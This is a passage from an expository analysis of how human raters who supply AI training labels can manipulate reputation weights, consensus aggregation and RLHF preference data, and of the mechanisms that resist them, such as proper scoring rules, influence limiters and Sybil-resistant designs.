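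The system ran in production, but its data are confidential, so Beskorovainyi tested the rule on twelve simulated raters. Five were right on 85–97% of tasks, five on 58–72%, and two on 35–50%. The results are averages over 60 runs of 1,500 items each.

| Votes per item | Majority vote | Agreement weights | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% |
| 5 | 87.3% | 88.1% | 94.4% |
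| 7 | 91.0% | 93.2% | 97.0% |

The agreement weights hardly improved on a plain majority vote, because nearly everyone ended up with the same weight. A rater who agrees with the consensus 90% of the time gains 0.08 per item on average and reaches the maximum after about a dozen items. One who agrees 60% of the time gains 0.02 and reaches it after about fifty. The median final weight was 2 for both the good and the mediocre raters. Under the log-odds rule, by contrast, a rater with 91% accuracy would count almost four times as much as one with 65%. With three votes per item, even the two worst raters finished at about 1.9. Running the agreement-weighting rule over the data up to twenty times changed its accuracy by at most 0.11 points.

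Better labels also produced better classifiers. When Beskorovainyi trained the most accurate type of model on the simulated labels, the Dawid–Skene version scored 1.2 to 1.8 points higher than the majority-vote version on F1, a 100-point measure that accounts for both missed items and false alarms.

These results somewhat overstate how well Dawid–Skene works, because the simulated raters err independently, as the method assumes. The simulation also has no strategic raters. Its two "adversarial" raters are just inaccurate, and neither builds a good record or chooses when to lie.

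The blunt rule has one advantage against a strategic rater, which is that it caps a veteran's weight at twice a newcomer's, however long the veteran's record. But the cap also makes misreporting easy to sustain, since a rater can oppose the consensus on 40% of tasks and still gradually return to the maximum weight.

### Promotion from rater to reviewer

A good record can also earn a rater authority over other people's work. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which an AI model drafts detailed captions for short videos and people write critiques that the model uses to correct them. More than 600 people applied. Before working on captions, they had to pass several multiple-choice exams, complete paid training and label visual features in over 300 videos with consistently good results. About 20 became captioners, and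 about eight of these later became reviewers. Captioners can qualify for promotion with 80–90% accuracy on three consecutive sets of ten videos, if they finish at least one set a day.

Pay for each set depends on the captioner's accuracy:

| Captioner's lowest accuracy on any task in the set | Captioner's pay | Reviewer's pay |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | $35 | $15 |
| Between 70% and 90% | $30 | $20 |
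| 70% or less | $25 | $25 |
| 50% or less | $20 | $30 |
| 30% or less | $15 | $35 |

The two payments always add up to $50, so every dollar that a captioner loses goes to the reviewer. Reviewers therefore have no reason to approve bad work, and a captioner and reviewer who collude can't increase their joint pay for a set. But colluding can still improve the captioner's record and chances of promotion. A reviewer acting alone also has a reason to find fault with good work.

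The project limits this temptation by letting captioners see the corrections and appeal to the managers. The managers also check reviewers' work at random, make them redo a batch if they find major problems, and suspend them after three such incidents. If redoing a batch takes $40 worth of a reviewer's time, claiming an undeserved $5 brings no gain on average once the managers catch it at least one time in eight. For an undeserved $20, they have to catch it at least half the time. The threat of suspension lowers both of these rates, especially for reviewers who expect to stay in the job.

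Cen and colleagues found that the extra stage of review improved the data. A model trained on reviewed critiques picked the better of two captions 89.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a model trained on critiques from before the review. This is good evidence for having a second person check the work, but it is little evidence about the pay scheme, because the comparison did not vary what reviewers earned.

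### Building a reputation and spending it

In a build-and-spend attack, a rater earns a high reputation through honest work, then uses the weight it carries to misreport where it matters. For example, a rater with 95% accuracy has a log-odds weight of 2.94. Three honest raters with 70% accuracy have weights of 0.85 each, or 2.54 in total, so the one rater outvotes them. A fourth such rater would bring the honest total to 3.39, enough to outvote the attacker.

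These weights are sensible when raters are honest. When one rater with 95% accuracy disagrees with three at 70%, the one is right about 60% of the time, but only 39% of the time against four. The calculation goes wrong with an attacker only because their past accuracy no longer reflects the accuracy of their current ratings.

Suppose the attacker has passed 190 of the 200 checks behind their score, then starts misreporting on every task while the company audits one task in ten. Their weight falls to 2.54 once the audits have caught five false reports, by which time they will have made about fifty. If they had instead passed 1,900 of 2,000 checks, the same drop would take fifty failed audits and about 500 false reports. When the score is a lifetime average, a longer honest record therefore lets the attacker make more false reports before losing the same amount of weight.

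A patient attacker can keep a good reputation score while misreporting. A rater capable of 99% accuracy can misreport on 4% of tasks and maintain 95% accuracy indefinitely. To the company, they look like a good rater who makes occasional mistakes.

More checking while raters build their reputations doesn't help, because attackers are still behaving honestly. Suppose five in a hundred raters plan to misreport later but for now work exactly as well as the others. Even after a rater passes a thousand checks, the company should still put the chance that they are an attacker at 5%. Selecting raters by score can even raise the proportion of attackers. If all five attackers take enough care to reach the top score but only half of the honest raters do, about one in ten top-scoring raters is an attacker.

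### Why an easy record proves little

Average accuracy hides differences between tasks, even if nobody lies. A rater who gets 980 of 1,000 easy tasks and five of ten hard ones right has an overall accuracy of 97.5% and a weight of 3.67. On the hard tasks, the rater does no better than chance and should have a weight of 0. Easy tasks are also the quickest way to build a score, so raters who can choose their work have a reason to avoid hard ones.

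The company can keep a separate score for each subject and level of difficulty, but each score is then based on fewer checks. Two hundred checks spread over twenty subjects leave ten per subject, too few to tell a good rater from a mediocre one.

Separate scores still don't account for a rater's motives. A rater who has honestly judged a thousand answers about cough medicine has shown that they can recognize a bad medical answer, but they might still approve one about a drug whose maker is paying them. Only tasks on which a rater has something to gain provide direct evidence of whether they stay honest in that situation, so the company has to concentrate its audits on those tasks, if it can identify them.

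### When the crowd sets the standard

Build-and-spend attacks require raters to do good work at first, but if reputation depends on agreement with the consensus, a large enough group can earn high scores from the start by misreporting in the same way.

Suppose honest raters are right with probability p and a fraction c of a large crowd always reports the wrong answer. The wrong answer gets the votes of this group and of the honest raters who make a mistake, so it wins when

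c + (1 − c)(1 − p) > 1/2, or equivalently c > 1 − 1/(2p).

When honest raters are right 90% of the time, the group needs 44% of the crowd to capture a task. At 80% it needs 37.5%, and at 70% it needs 29%. Difficult tasks are easier to capture because honest raters make more mistakes on them, and those mistakes add to the group's votes.

Reputation weights then widen the colluders' margin. Suppose 1,000 raters all vote on every task under Beskorovainyi's rule. If 400 of them collude and the other 600 are right 80% of the time, the first vote goes 520 to 480 for the wrong answer. The colluders and the honest raters who made a mistake each gain 0.1, while everyone who was right loses 0.1. After ten tasks, every colluder has the maximum weight of 2, and the average honest rater has fallen to 0.4. That gives the colluders a total weight of 800 and the honest raters 240. Most of the honest raters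 would look unreliable from their scores.

With 350 colluders, the colluders lose the first vote 520 to 480. After ten tasks, they have no weight left and the average honest rater has a weight of 1.6. The same rule therefore suppresses a group just below the threshold size and gives control to one just above it.

Dawid–Skene estimation has a related weakness. Swapping "safe" and "unsafe" in all its estimates of the true labels, and adjusting every rater's error rates to match, fits the reports equally well. Only the starting guess, the majority vote, determines which version the method produces.

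A minority of raters who copy the same chatbot can also distort this method's estimates, just as they can profit from peer prediction. Suppose safe and unsafe answers are equally common, five raters judge independently and are right 70% of the time, and three others copy a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. Treating the chatbot's verdicts as the truth then fits the reports better than using the real answers, because it explains why the three copiers never disagree. With that fit, the method rates the copiers as perfectly accurate and underestimates the honest raters' accuracy.

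In Beskorovainyi's production system, an AI classifier that passes a quality test votes alongside the human raters. Its vote starts with the same weight as a person's and is updated in the same way. The classifier is trained on the raters' earlier consensus, helps set the new consensus, and is later retrained on it, so its errors can reinforce themselves. Beskorovainyi suggests capping the classifier's weight and sending a fixed share of items only to people, but has tested neither.

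The remedy for all these cases is evidence from outside the crowd. If only gold questions and audits change the weights, a majority can still win a vote but can't lower anyone's reputation. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, instead requires agreement between people who usually disagree.

### Starting again with a new account

A bad reputation is a punishment only if the rater can't discard it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when people can freely abandon a name and return under a new one.

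In their model, players meet at random and each decides whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats a cooperative partner, the cheater earns 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. Everyone can look up the history of every name, and in each round some players leave and newcomers replace them.

When names are permanent, everyone can cooperate all the time, because a player who cheats is cheated in the next round. If players can change their names freely, a player can cheat, register again and meet another trusting partner, earning 2 in every round instead of 1. The other players can prevent this by treating newcomers badly until they have proved themselves, which gives a player with a good name something to lose. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues.

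Dues are unfair to honest newcomers and waste chances to cooperate, so Friedman and Resnick asked whether a better arrangement exists. Everyone could stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats. This deters cheating in theory, but a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for everyone. They proved that in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces substantially more cooperation than dues do, so some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when names are free.

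Rating tasks differ from this game, but there too, no score can keep a rater below the level at which new accounts start. Under the product-labelling rule, a rater whose weight has fallen to 0 can open a new account and immediately get a weight of 1. The log-odds rule with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure is safer, because an account without a record has an estimated accuracy of 50% and a weight of 0. But a new account can still gain influence with little work, since answering ten gold questions in a row correctly raises its weight to 2.40, enough to outvote two raters with 70% accuracy.

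Dues must at least match what a rater can gain by misbehaving and starting again under a new identity. The months of training in the video-captioning project would be a strong deterrent because only a few applicants get through, even though the project pays people during training. An entry fee would work too, but Friedman and Resnick point out that it excludes people who expect to earn little. They prefer an identifier that a person can obtain only once in each setting. An outside organization checks that nobody gets two, and encryption hides which identifier belongs to whom. Raters could then stay anonymous but couldn't escape a bad record.

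### One person with many accounts

A rater who can open a second account can also run several at once. This is called a Sybil attack, and it makes the weights wrong even if every account has an accurate score. Three independent raters with 70% accuracy should get a combined weight of 2.54. If one person controls all three accounts and votes the same way with each, the company should count those votes as one opinion with a weight of 0.85, but it counts that opinion three times.

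Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that a large class of reputation systems, called symmetric systems, can't prevent this. Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, defines a symmetric system as one where reputations stay the same if someone relabels the accounts. Scores therefore depend only on the pattern of links between accounts, such as who has approved whose work. The theorem assumes that an attacker can create unlimited accounts and invent any links among them, and it excludes systems that give everyone the same score.

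An attacker can use fake accounts to build a complete copy of the network, with the same links as the original. The most trusted real account then has a fake copy in the same position. A symmetric system must give both accounts the same reputation, so the attacker controls an account that ranks as high as any other.

Reputation systems can resist this attack by treating some accounts as special from the start. Cheng and Friedman showed that certain asymmetric systems of this kind resist it, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) note in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. A practical example is SumUp, which Tran, Min and colleagues (2009) present in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*. SumUp collects votes along links of trust between users and restricts how many votes can pass through each link. This limits an attacker's false votes to the number of links from honest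 users to the attacker's accounts, so someone with a thousand fake accounts but only three such links gets at most three votes.

*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) studies the trade-offs in systems that try to resist fake accounts without a trusted party. A rating company has an easier problem because it can be the trusted party. It can check identity documents and give its own gold answers and auditors a special status that no attacker can copy.

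Gold questions alone make the attack more work, but they don't limit how much weight an attacker can gain. If ten correct answers earn an account a weight of 2.40, an attacker with a hundred accounts can gain a total weight of 240 by giving a thousand correct answers. With a good chatbot, the attacker could supply those answers in an afternoon.

### Limiting the damage a rater can do

In 2007, Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed limiting the harm that any account can do, instead of trying to identify bad raters. They summarize the idea in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. Although they designed it for systems that predict whether someone will like a book or a film, it applies to any setting where ratings arrive one at a time and the correct answer sometimes becomes known later.

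The influence limiter algorithm records how each rating changes the system's prediction. Once the correct answer is known, it measures how much the change improved or worsened the prediction. Suppose the system gives a 50% chance that an AI answer is unsafe, and a rater's report moves this to 60%. If an audit then finds the answer unsafe, the squared error has fallen from 0.25 to 0.16, and the rater receives a credit of 0.09.

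Before the next rating, the algorithm scales down the rater's influence so that they can do no more damage than their accumulated credit plus a small starting allowance. A false report that would move a correct prediction from 90% to 10% raises the squared error from 0.01 to 0.81, so the damage is 0.80. The algorithm would apply that report in full only after about nine honest reports like the one above. If the rater has less credit, the prediction moves by less.

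The starting allowance is c/n, where c is the total damage the company will tolerate and n is the largest number of accounts it expects an attacker to have. The harm an account does can exceed the good it does by at most c/n, so n accounts together can do at most c in net damage. Resnick and Sami call such a system (n, c)-robust. The guarantee doesn't depend on how many of the raters are honest, whereas scores based on agreement with the consensus do. A rater who wants as much influence as possible also does best by rating honestly.

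This protection also loses information from honest newcomers, because the algorithm ignores most of what they report until they have earned credit. Resnick and Sami proved that it discards an amount of information at most proportional to log(n/c) from each honest rater, and that every (n, c)-robust system must discard an amount of this order in the worst case. Any system needs many ratings to tell an informed rater from someone who guesses at random, and until it has them it must limit the influence of both.

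The wait for honest raters to earn influence stays manageable because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of accounts. Suppose the company tolerates one unit of damage and expects at most 1,000 accounts, so each account starts with an allowance of 0.001. If an honest rater's allowance grows by 10% with each rating, it reaches one unit after about 73 ratings. Protecting against a million accounts, a thousand times as many, only doubles the wait to about 145 ratings. But if the number of accounts has no limit, the starting allowance has to be zero and nobody can ever earn influence, so a useful system of this kind still needs some control over who can register.

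The influence limiter limits build-and-spend attacks but doesn't prevent them. A rater who has improved many predictions can later do almost as much harm, leaving the company about where it would have been without that rater. This is acceptable if all tasks matter equally, but if they don't, a rater can earn credit on hundreds of trivial answers and use it to do harm on the few that matter.

The limiter also counts only the immediate change to a prediction. Resnick and Sami point out that a false rating can mislead later predictions too, and their bound excludes this harm. The omission matters for AI training because a reward model can spread the effect of one false report to many other answers.

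Getting the correct answers is also difficult. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) presents a system with strong guarantees even when most users are malicious. But each user in that model decides whether to accept an offer and then finds out how good it was, so honest users always have some experience of their own to rely on. A company that buys ratings finds out how good a rating was only if it pays for an audit, so the influence limiter can add or deduct credit only on audited tasks.

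## When weighting raters by accuracy keeps them honest

A company that weights raters by their past accuracy gives them a reason to be accurate, but not always to say what they believe. Some accuracy measures reward exaggeration, and even a sound measure can do so if the company converts it into weights incorrectly.

### Scores that make honesty the best bet

Suppose a rater thinks there is a 70% chance that answer A is better than answer B, and the company later finds out which is better. The company scores the reported probability by its squared error. If the rater reports 0.7, the error is 0.3² = 0.09 if A is better and 0.7² = 0.49 if B is better. By the rater's own belief, the expected error is

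0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

A rater who reports 1 instead has no error 70% of the time and an error of 1 otherwise, so their expected squared error is 0.30. For any belief b and report p, the expected squared error is (p − b)² + b(1 − b). The rater can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if they report what they believe, which makes squared error a proper scoring rule.

Measuring accuracy by absolute error, the distance between report and outcome, does not keep raters honest. If a rater thinks the outcome is more likely to be 1 than 0, their expected error falls steadily as their report moves towards 1, so their best choice is to exaggerate and report 1.

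| Report by a rater who believes 0.7 | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When experts exaggerate, the company loses information it needs. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives the example of two experts who put the chance of an event at 49% and 100%. Their average, about 75%, clearly favours the event. Under absolute error, the first expert reports 0%, so the average becomes 50% and the company sees a tie.

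They also calculated how much this can increase error for a company that judges itself by absolute error. With honest experts, a standard rule that follows the side with more weight has at most about twice the total error of the best single expert. With strategic experts, it can have four times the best expert's error. Updating the weights with a suitable proper scoring rule lowers the limit to about 3.4, but they proved that no rule of this type that keeps experts honest can lower it to two. These are worst cases, and in their simulations the rules that keep experts honest did much better than the standard one.

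### From a score to a weight

Most weighting schemes multiply a rater's weight by some factor after each outcome. Roughgarden and Schrijvers proved that a rater who wants the highest expected weight will report honestly exactly when this factor is a proper scoring rule. Computing the factor from a proper scoring rule does not guarantee honest reporting.

The simplest honest update is linear in the squared error:

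new weight = old weight × (1 − α × squared error),

where α, the step size, sets how fast weights react. The expected factor falls in proportion to the expected squared error, so the rater who believes 0.7 still does best by reporting 0.7.

Hedge, a standard algorithm for learning whom to trust, instead multiplies the weight by e^(−α × squared error). With α = 1, the rater who believes 0.7 expects to keep 82.4% of their weight by reporting 0.7 and 83.1% by reporting about 0.81, their best choice. The exponential curve flattens out, so large errors reduce the weight less than they would under the linear rule. If the rater reports 0.81 and is wrong, the squared error is 0.66 and they lose 48% of their weight, compared with 66% under the linear rule with the same α.

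The temptation to exaggerate depends heavily on the step size. With α = 0.1, the best report for the same rater is about 0.71. Step sizes are usually small when a company expects many rounds, so the exponential rule can reward exaggeration in theory but cause little of it in practice.

Which of the two rules works better also depends on how raters feel about risk. Some may care about proportional changes, so that halving their weight hurts as much as doubling it helps. These raters are honest under the exponential rule, because the logarithm of their weight falls in proportion to the squared error. Under the linear rule with α = 0.5, a rater of this kind whose true belief is 0.7 reports about 0.66 to avoid a large loss. No update rule can make both these raters and those who care about their expected weight report exactly what they believe.

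### When only relative weight counts

A rater's influence depends on their share of the total weight, since doubling every weight changes nobody's influence. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, therefore assume that raters want to maximize that share. They show that honest reporting is then no longer always a rater's best strategy under the linear update.

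Suppose nineteen raters are sure that B is better and report 0, while a twentieth thinks the chances are even. All start with the same weight, and α is 0.5. If A turns out to be better, the nineteen lose half their weight and the total drops from 20 to just over 10. If B is better, the total stays close to 20. The same weight is therefore almost twice as large a share of the total when A wins, so the twentieth rater wants to keep more of it in that case. Their best report is about 0.64 instead of the honest 0.5. With α = 0.1, it is 0.52, so the rater still gains by exaggerating their disagreement with the others.

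Freeman and colleagues fix this by comparing each rater with the group:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own error − average error)),

where η is the step size and the average counts each rater's error in proportion to their share. The new shares automatically add up to 1, so the company doesn't have to rescale them, which was what created the incentive to exaggerate. A rater's expected share now falls in proportion to their own expected error, and honesty is again the best choice whatever the others report.

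A rule that keeps raters honest is useful only if it also finds the good raters. The usual test is regret, which is the rule's total loss minus that of the best single rater in hindsight. For K raters and T rounds, this rule's regret is at most 2√(T ln K), so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. Freeman and colleagues have a version for when the company consults only one rater per round. Its regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3), so it learns more slowly.

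The relative rule encourages honesty but has a weaker theoretical guarantee than Hedge has when raters are honest. With squared error and honest raters, Hedge can keep its regret below a limit that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. On forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight prediction contest, the new rules had almost the same regret as two standard ones, but more than Hedge can achieve with squared error. Because the forecasts came from an existing contest, the test doesn't show how people would respond to the new rules.

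The guarantee also covers only raters who care about their share in the next round. For raters who look further ahead, the researchers adapted a method from forecasting competitions. The adapted method keeps them honest, but the evidence that its regret shrinks comes from simulations.

### A mechanism for AI preference data

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply the linear update to the training of language models. Each round has three stages:

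1. Raters see a set of prompts with two answers each. For every pair, they report the probability that the first answer is better.
2. The company averages the reports using the raters' current weights, then trains the model on the result with direct preference optimization.
3. The company later learns which answers really were better and updates the weights.

Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and the update is

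new weight = old weight × (1 − α × mean squared error over the round's pairs).

With α = 0.2, a rater whose mean squared error is 0.09 keeps 98.2% of their weight each round, and one whose error is 0.25 keeps 95%. After fifty rounds their weights are 0.40 and 0.08, so the better rater counts about five times as much.

Hao and Duan prove that no rater can increase their expected total weight over all rounds by misreporting. A false report lowers the expected weight in the next round, and every later weight is a multiple of that one. Roughgarden and Schrijvers had already shown that this update rewards honest reports, so Hao and Duan's contribution is applying it to preference data. The raters in the model want influence over the company's average, which depends on their relative weight, but the proof covers only their raw weight. Freeman and colleagues' example therefore also applies here,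 and a rater who cares about relative influence can gain by exaggerating disagreement.

For N raters and T rounds, the regret is at most 3√(T ln N / 2) if the company sets α to suit the number of rounds. Suppose twenty raters work in weekly rounds, as in the researchers' example schedule. After a year, the bound on average regret is 0.51 per round. This is weaker than what the company could guarantee by ignoring its raters and always reporting 0.5, which would never give an error above 0.25. The bound on average regret eventually approaches zero, but it falls below 0.05 per round only after about 5,400 rounds, or more than a century. The mechanism may learn much faster than this worst case, and shorter rounds would help.

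### The extended version

In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) keep the same update and prove that Hedge rewards exaggeration and that a rater can also game Dawid–Skene-type methods. For example, if everyone else reports "safe", a rater who has doubts raises their estimated reliability by reporting "safe" too.

They also calculate how soon a better newcomer overtakes an established rater. If α = 0.2, the newcomer's mean squared error is 0.09, the established rater's is 0.25, and the established rater starts with ten times the weight, the newcomer catches up after about 70 rounds. The time depends on how much weight the established rater starts with, regardless of how they earned it.

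Another extension covers a company that can consult only one rater per round. It picks a rater at random, with probability proportional to weight, and updates only that rater's weight. The update divides the rater's error by the chance of being picked, so that raters whom the company seldom consults aren't penalized less. Every weight also has a floor, β, so that every rater can still be picked. Hao and Duan claim that regret still grows only with the square root of T, which would improve on Freeman and colleagues' T^(2/3).

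This claim doesn't seem to hold. One step of the proof replaces 1/N with 2β/N, treating 2β/N as larger because β is at most 1/2. But 2β/N is larger only if β is at least 1/2, and the paper sets β close to zero in long runs.

The floor also means that the company eventually picks raters almost at random. Every error shrinks the part of a rater's weight above the floor, even for the best rater, so all weights sink towards the floor over time. Suppose the best of five raters has a mean squared error of 0.09 and the other four have 0.25. With the paper's settings for 100,000 rounds, the best rater's chance of being picked rises to about 77% a third of the way through, but falls to about 25% by the end, close to the 20% of a random draw.

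### What the experiments tested

Neither paper tested how people respond to the weights. The 2024 experiments used the task of comparing summaries of real Reddit posts, but Hao and Duan generated the raters' preferences and the correct answers at random. In a run with five simulated raters and 100 rounds of fifty pairs, more accurate raters ended up with higher weights. With 100 raters, average regret fell towards zero under accuracy weighting but stayed well above zero under a plain average and under the median report. It is disputed whether the median rule itself keeps raters honest.

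The first experiments of 2026 also used synthetic data, and they were easy. The best of the five raters was never more than 0.1 away from the truth. The second-best was off by about 0.5, no better than always reporting 0.5, and the other three mostly favoured the wrong answer. After 500 rounds, the best rater had over 90% of the weight. In the version that consults one rater per round, the best rater's chance of being picked was nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds. Such an accurate rater loses little weight, so the problem with the floor would not show up in this run.

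The later experiments used real measurements, but not human judgments. In a dataset of about 500,000 transmissions, five radio receivers estimated whether each of four WiFi channels was busy. Hao and Duan combined these estimates by different methods and used the results to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to answer "busy" or "idle". Their mechanism got the highest score at every model size they tried. The score counts cases where the trained model is right and the original GPT-2 is wrong, but it doesn't subtract cases where training spoiled a correct answer. Radio receivers also don't misreport to increase their future weight, so any strategic reports in this experiment had to come from the researchers' assumptions.

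### When the company never learns the truth

A proper scoring rule rewards raters for forecasting whatever answer the company will later record, even if that answer is wrong.

The 2024 paper assumes that customers' experience reveals which answer was better. The 2026 paper takes a more cautious approach, focusing on questions with a physical answer, such as whether a road is congested. In California, nearly 40,000 pavement detectors can provide that answer after a delay. Hao and Duan state that ordinary crowd work, such as tasks on Mechanical Turk, has no such later check. Most judgments of AI output, such as which of two essays is better, also lack one.

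Audits can replace the detectors for some tasks. If the company audits one task in twenty at random and updates weights only on those, raters still do best by reporting honestly, as long as they can't guess which tasks it will audit. But the company then needs about twenty times as many tasks to tell good raters from bad ones.

Auditors also make mistakes. Hao and Duan analyse random mistakes that reverse the recorded answer with probability ε. A rater with belief b then does best by reporting (1 − 2ε)b + ε. If the auditor is wrong 10% of the time, a rater who is 90% sure reports 0.82. This distortion is mild, but the bound on average regret rises by 2ε, or 0.2 per round, nearly as much as the 0.25 a company risks by always reporting 0.5.

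Systematic mistakes distort reports far more. Suppose a pharmacist is 90% sure that an AI answer describes a dangerous drug combination, but expects the auditor to recognize the danger only 40% of the time. If the auditor never raises a false alarm, the chance that the company records the answer as unsafe is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The scoring rule is designed to reward predicting the recorded label, so the pharmacist maximizes their future weight by reporting 0.36 instead of 0.9. The company then hears that the answer is probably safe, although the pharmacist, who knows more than the auditor, believes it is dangerous.

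The theory also assumes that reports can't change the outcome. This is reasonable for traffic, but an auditor may look at the raters' verdicts before deciding. Suppose the rater who believes 0.7 could raise the chance that the auditor chooses A to 90% by reporting 1. Their expected squared error would then be 0.10, instead of the 0.21 they would expect from reporting 0.7. The company can prevent this by hiding the reports from the auditor. That is harder when the later evidence comes from customers, because they are using a model that the company has just trained on those reports.

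### Extra accounts and shared reports

Proper scoring rules don't stop a rater from multiplying their influence with extra accounts, even if every report is honest.

In Hao and Duan's mechanism, even a good rater gains by opening a new account, because weights start at 1 and can only fall. The rater whose weight is 0.40 after fifty rounds can multiply their influence by 2.5 this way. The calculation for newcomers avoids this problem by assuming that they start below established raters, but the company has to make sure that they do.

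Roughgarden and Schrijvers proved that proper scoring rules also keep colluding groups honest, but they defined a group's interest narrowly, as the sum of the weights its members expect, each judging by their own beliefs. Colluders who share the proceeds care about the total weight they actually receive, and they can raise it by averaging their reports.

Suppose two raters with equal weights put the probability that answer A is better than B at 0.6 and 0.8. If they report honestly, their combined squared error is 0.20 if A is better and 1.00 if B is better. If both report 0.7, the error falls to 0.18 or 0.98, so together they lose less weight whichever answer is better. The company's average of the two reports doesn't change at first, but their records become identical. The weaker rater therefore gets the same weight as the stronger one and keeps it on tasks where they no longer share their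 views.

### When raters want to look expert

Companies seldom rely on a formula alone. Managers also judge from a rater's reports whether the rater knows the subject, so raters may report whatever makes them look competent. One result, which economists call reputational herding, is that advisers stay close to the expected view for fear of looking ill-informed.

Suppose 10% of AI answers are unsafe. Half of the raters are experts whose reading of an answer is right 90% of the time, and the other half are novices who are right 60% of the time. A rater doesn't know which kind they are, so on average their reading is right 75% of the time. If it suggests that an answer is unsafe, the chance that it really is unsafe rises from 10% to

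(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 25%.

The company asks only for "safe" or "unsafe" and assumes that raters report their own reading. It puts the chance that a rater is an expert at 60% after a correct report and 20% after a wrong one. A rater who reports "unsafe" will probably turn out to be wrong and can expect an estimate of 30%, compared with 50% for reporting "safe". The rater therefore suppresses a warning that would have multiplied the estimated danger by 2.5.

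Asking for probabilities and applying a fixed squared-error score solves this example, because the rater then does best by reporting a 25% chance of danger. But the problem can return if managers form their own view of raters' talent from the reports. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, 2006) models forecasters who want the market to think they are well informed. If the market takes their forecasts at face value, they move those forecasts towards what everyone expected beforehand. If the market anticipates this, the bias disappears, but the forecasts become less precise.

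Contests have the opposite effect. Ottaviani and Sørensen also found that when only the winner gets a prize, forecasters exaggerate their differences, because agreeing with the others gives them little chance of standing out. Freeman and colleagues mention the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting competitor that gave its top 2% the title of "Superforecasters" and perks such as paid conference travel. A company that promotes only its highest-scoring raters creates a similar contest, even if it updates their weights with a proper scoring rule.

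### When raters want more than weight

Weather forecasters who serve the public often overstate small chances of rain. Hao and Duan describe this as an attempt to gain influence. Roughgarden and Schrijvers instead explain that people dislike being surprised by rain, so forecasters may turn a 5% chance into 25%. This raises a forecaster's expected squared error by 0.2², or 0.04. A forecaster who cares more about pleasing the audience than about losing weight for that error will still do it.

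The same calculation shows how much weight a rater loses by lying. Suppose a rater judges fifty pairs per round with α = 0.2 and is 90% sure that A is better in one of them, but reports 10%. This raises their expected squared error on that pair by 0.8², or 0.64, and their mean error for the round by 0.0128, so they lose about a quarter of one percent of their weight. A rater who only wants weight has no reason to accept even that loss, but it is too small to deter someone whom a drug maker pays to favour its product.

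## Raters who want to steer the trained model

When raters care more about the model's answers than about their own reputation, the company needs to combine their reports so that lying doesn't move the model closer to what the liar wants.

### Why averages invite exaggeration

Suppose five raters say how cautious a model's medical answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the company adopts the mean. Their ideal values are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, so honest reports give a mean of 5. If the rater who wants 8 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 5.4, which is closer to 8. Hao and Duan mention users who give ratings of 0 or 10 for this reason.

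The other raters can do the same. Once nobody can gain by changing their report, the reports are 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. The mean happens to return to 5, but the company can no longer tell a mild opinion from a strong one.

The median of the honest reports is also 5, and the last rater can't raise it. A report of 10 leaves it at 5, and a report below 5 lowers it. No rater can gain by misreporting, as long as each has one ideal value and likes the result less the further it moves from that value in either direction. Hervé Moulin published the classic analysis of such rules in 1980. No group can misreport in a way that benefits all its members either, but bribes can still work. If the last rater pays the middle one to report 8, the median rises to 6.

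### Steering through a reward model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* models each rater's preferences as a list of weights, one for each of the many features of an AI answer. An answer's value to a rater is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Each rater compares a fixed set of answer pairs, and the company wants the model with the highest average value to the raters. A rater lies by labelling the pairs as someone with different weights would. The rater benefits if they can expect the lie to produce a better model, judged by their true weights. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can benefit from lying in this way.

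The paper shows that one liar can ruin a method that estimates everyone's weights and maximizes the total. The liar does it with a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose a model can give one of two answers:

| | Accuracy | Mentions of a product | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

Ten raters care only about accuracy and an eleventh cares only about mentions of the product, each with a weight of 1. Answer A is worth 9.9 in total and B is worth 0.1, so the model should give A. But if the method accepts weights up to 10, the eleventh rater can falsely claim a weight of 10 for bullet points. B then appears to be worth 9.95, so the model gives B, and the eleventh rater gains 0.1 while the others lose 9.9.

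Raters who only compare answers can still exaggerate, because the Bradley–Terry formula treats more consistent choices as a stronger preference. An honest rater who gives accuracy a weight of 1 picks an answer that is one unit more accurate about 73% of the time. A rater who wants the model to use more bullet points can exaggerate that preference by picking the answer with more of them every time.

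The company could rescale the weights so that everyone's preferences count as equally strong. That would stop this lie, but not a subtler one from the same paper. Suppose one rater values only the first of two features and another values only the second, each with a weight of 1. Answer A has half a unit of both features, while B has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. Adding the two raters' values gives A 1 and B 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Rescaling lowers B's total to 0.53, but B still wins because A's stays at 0.5.

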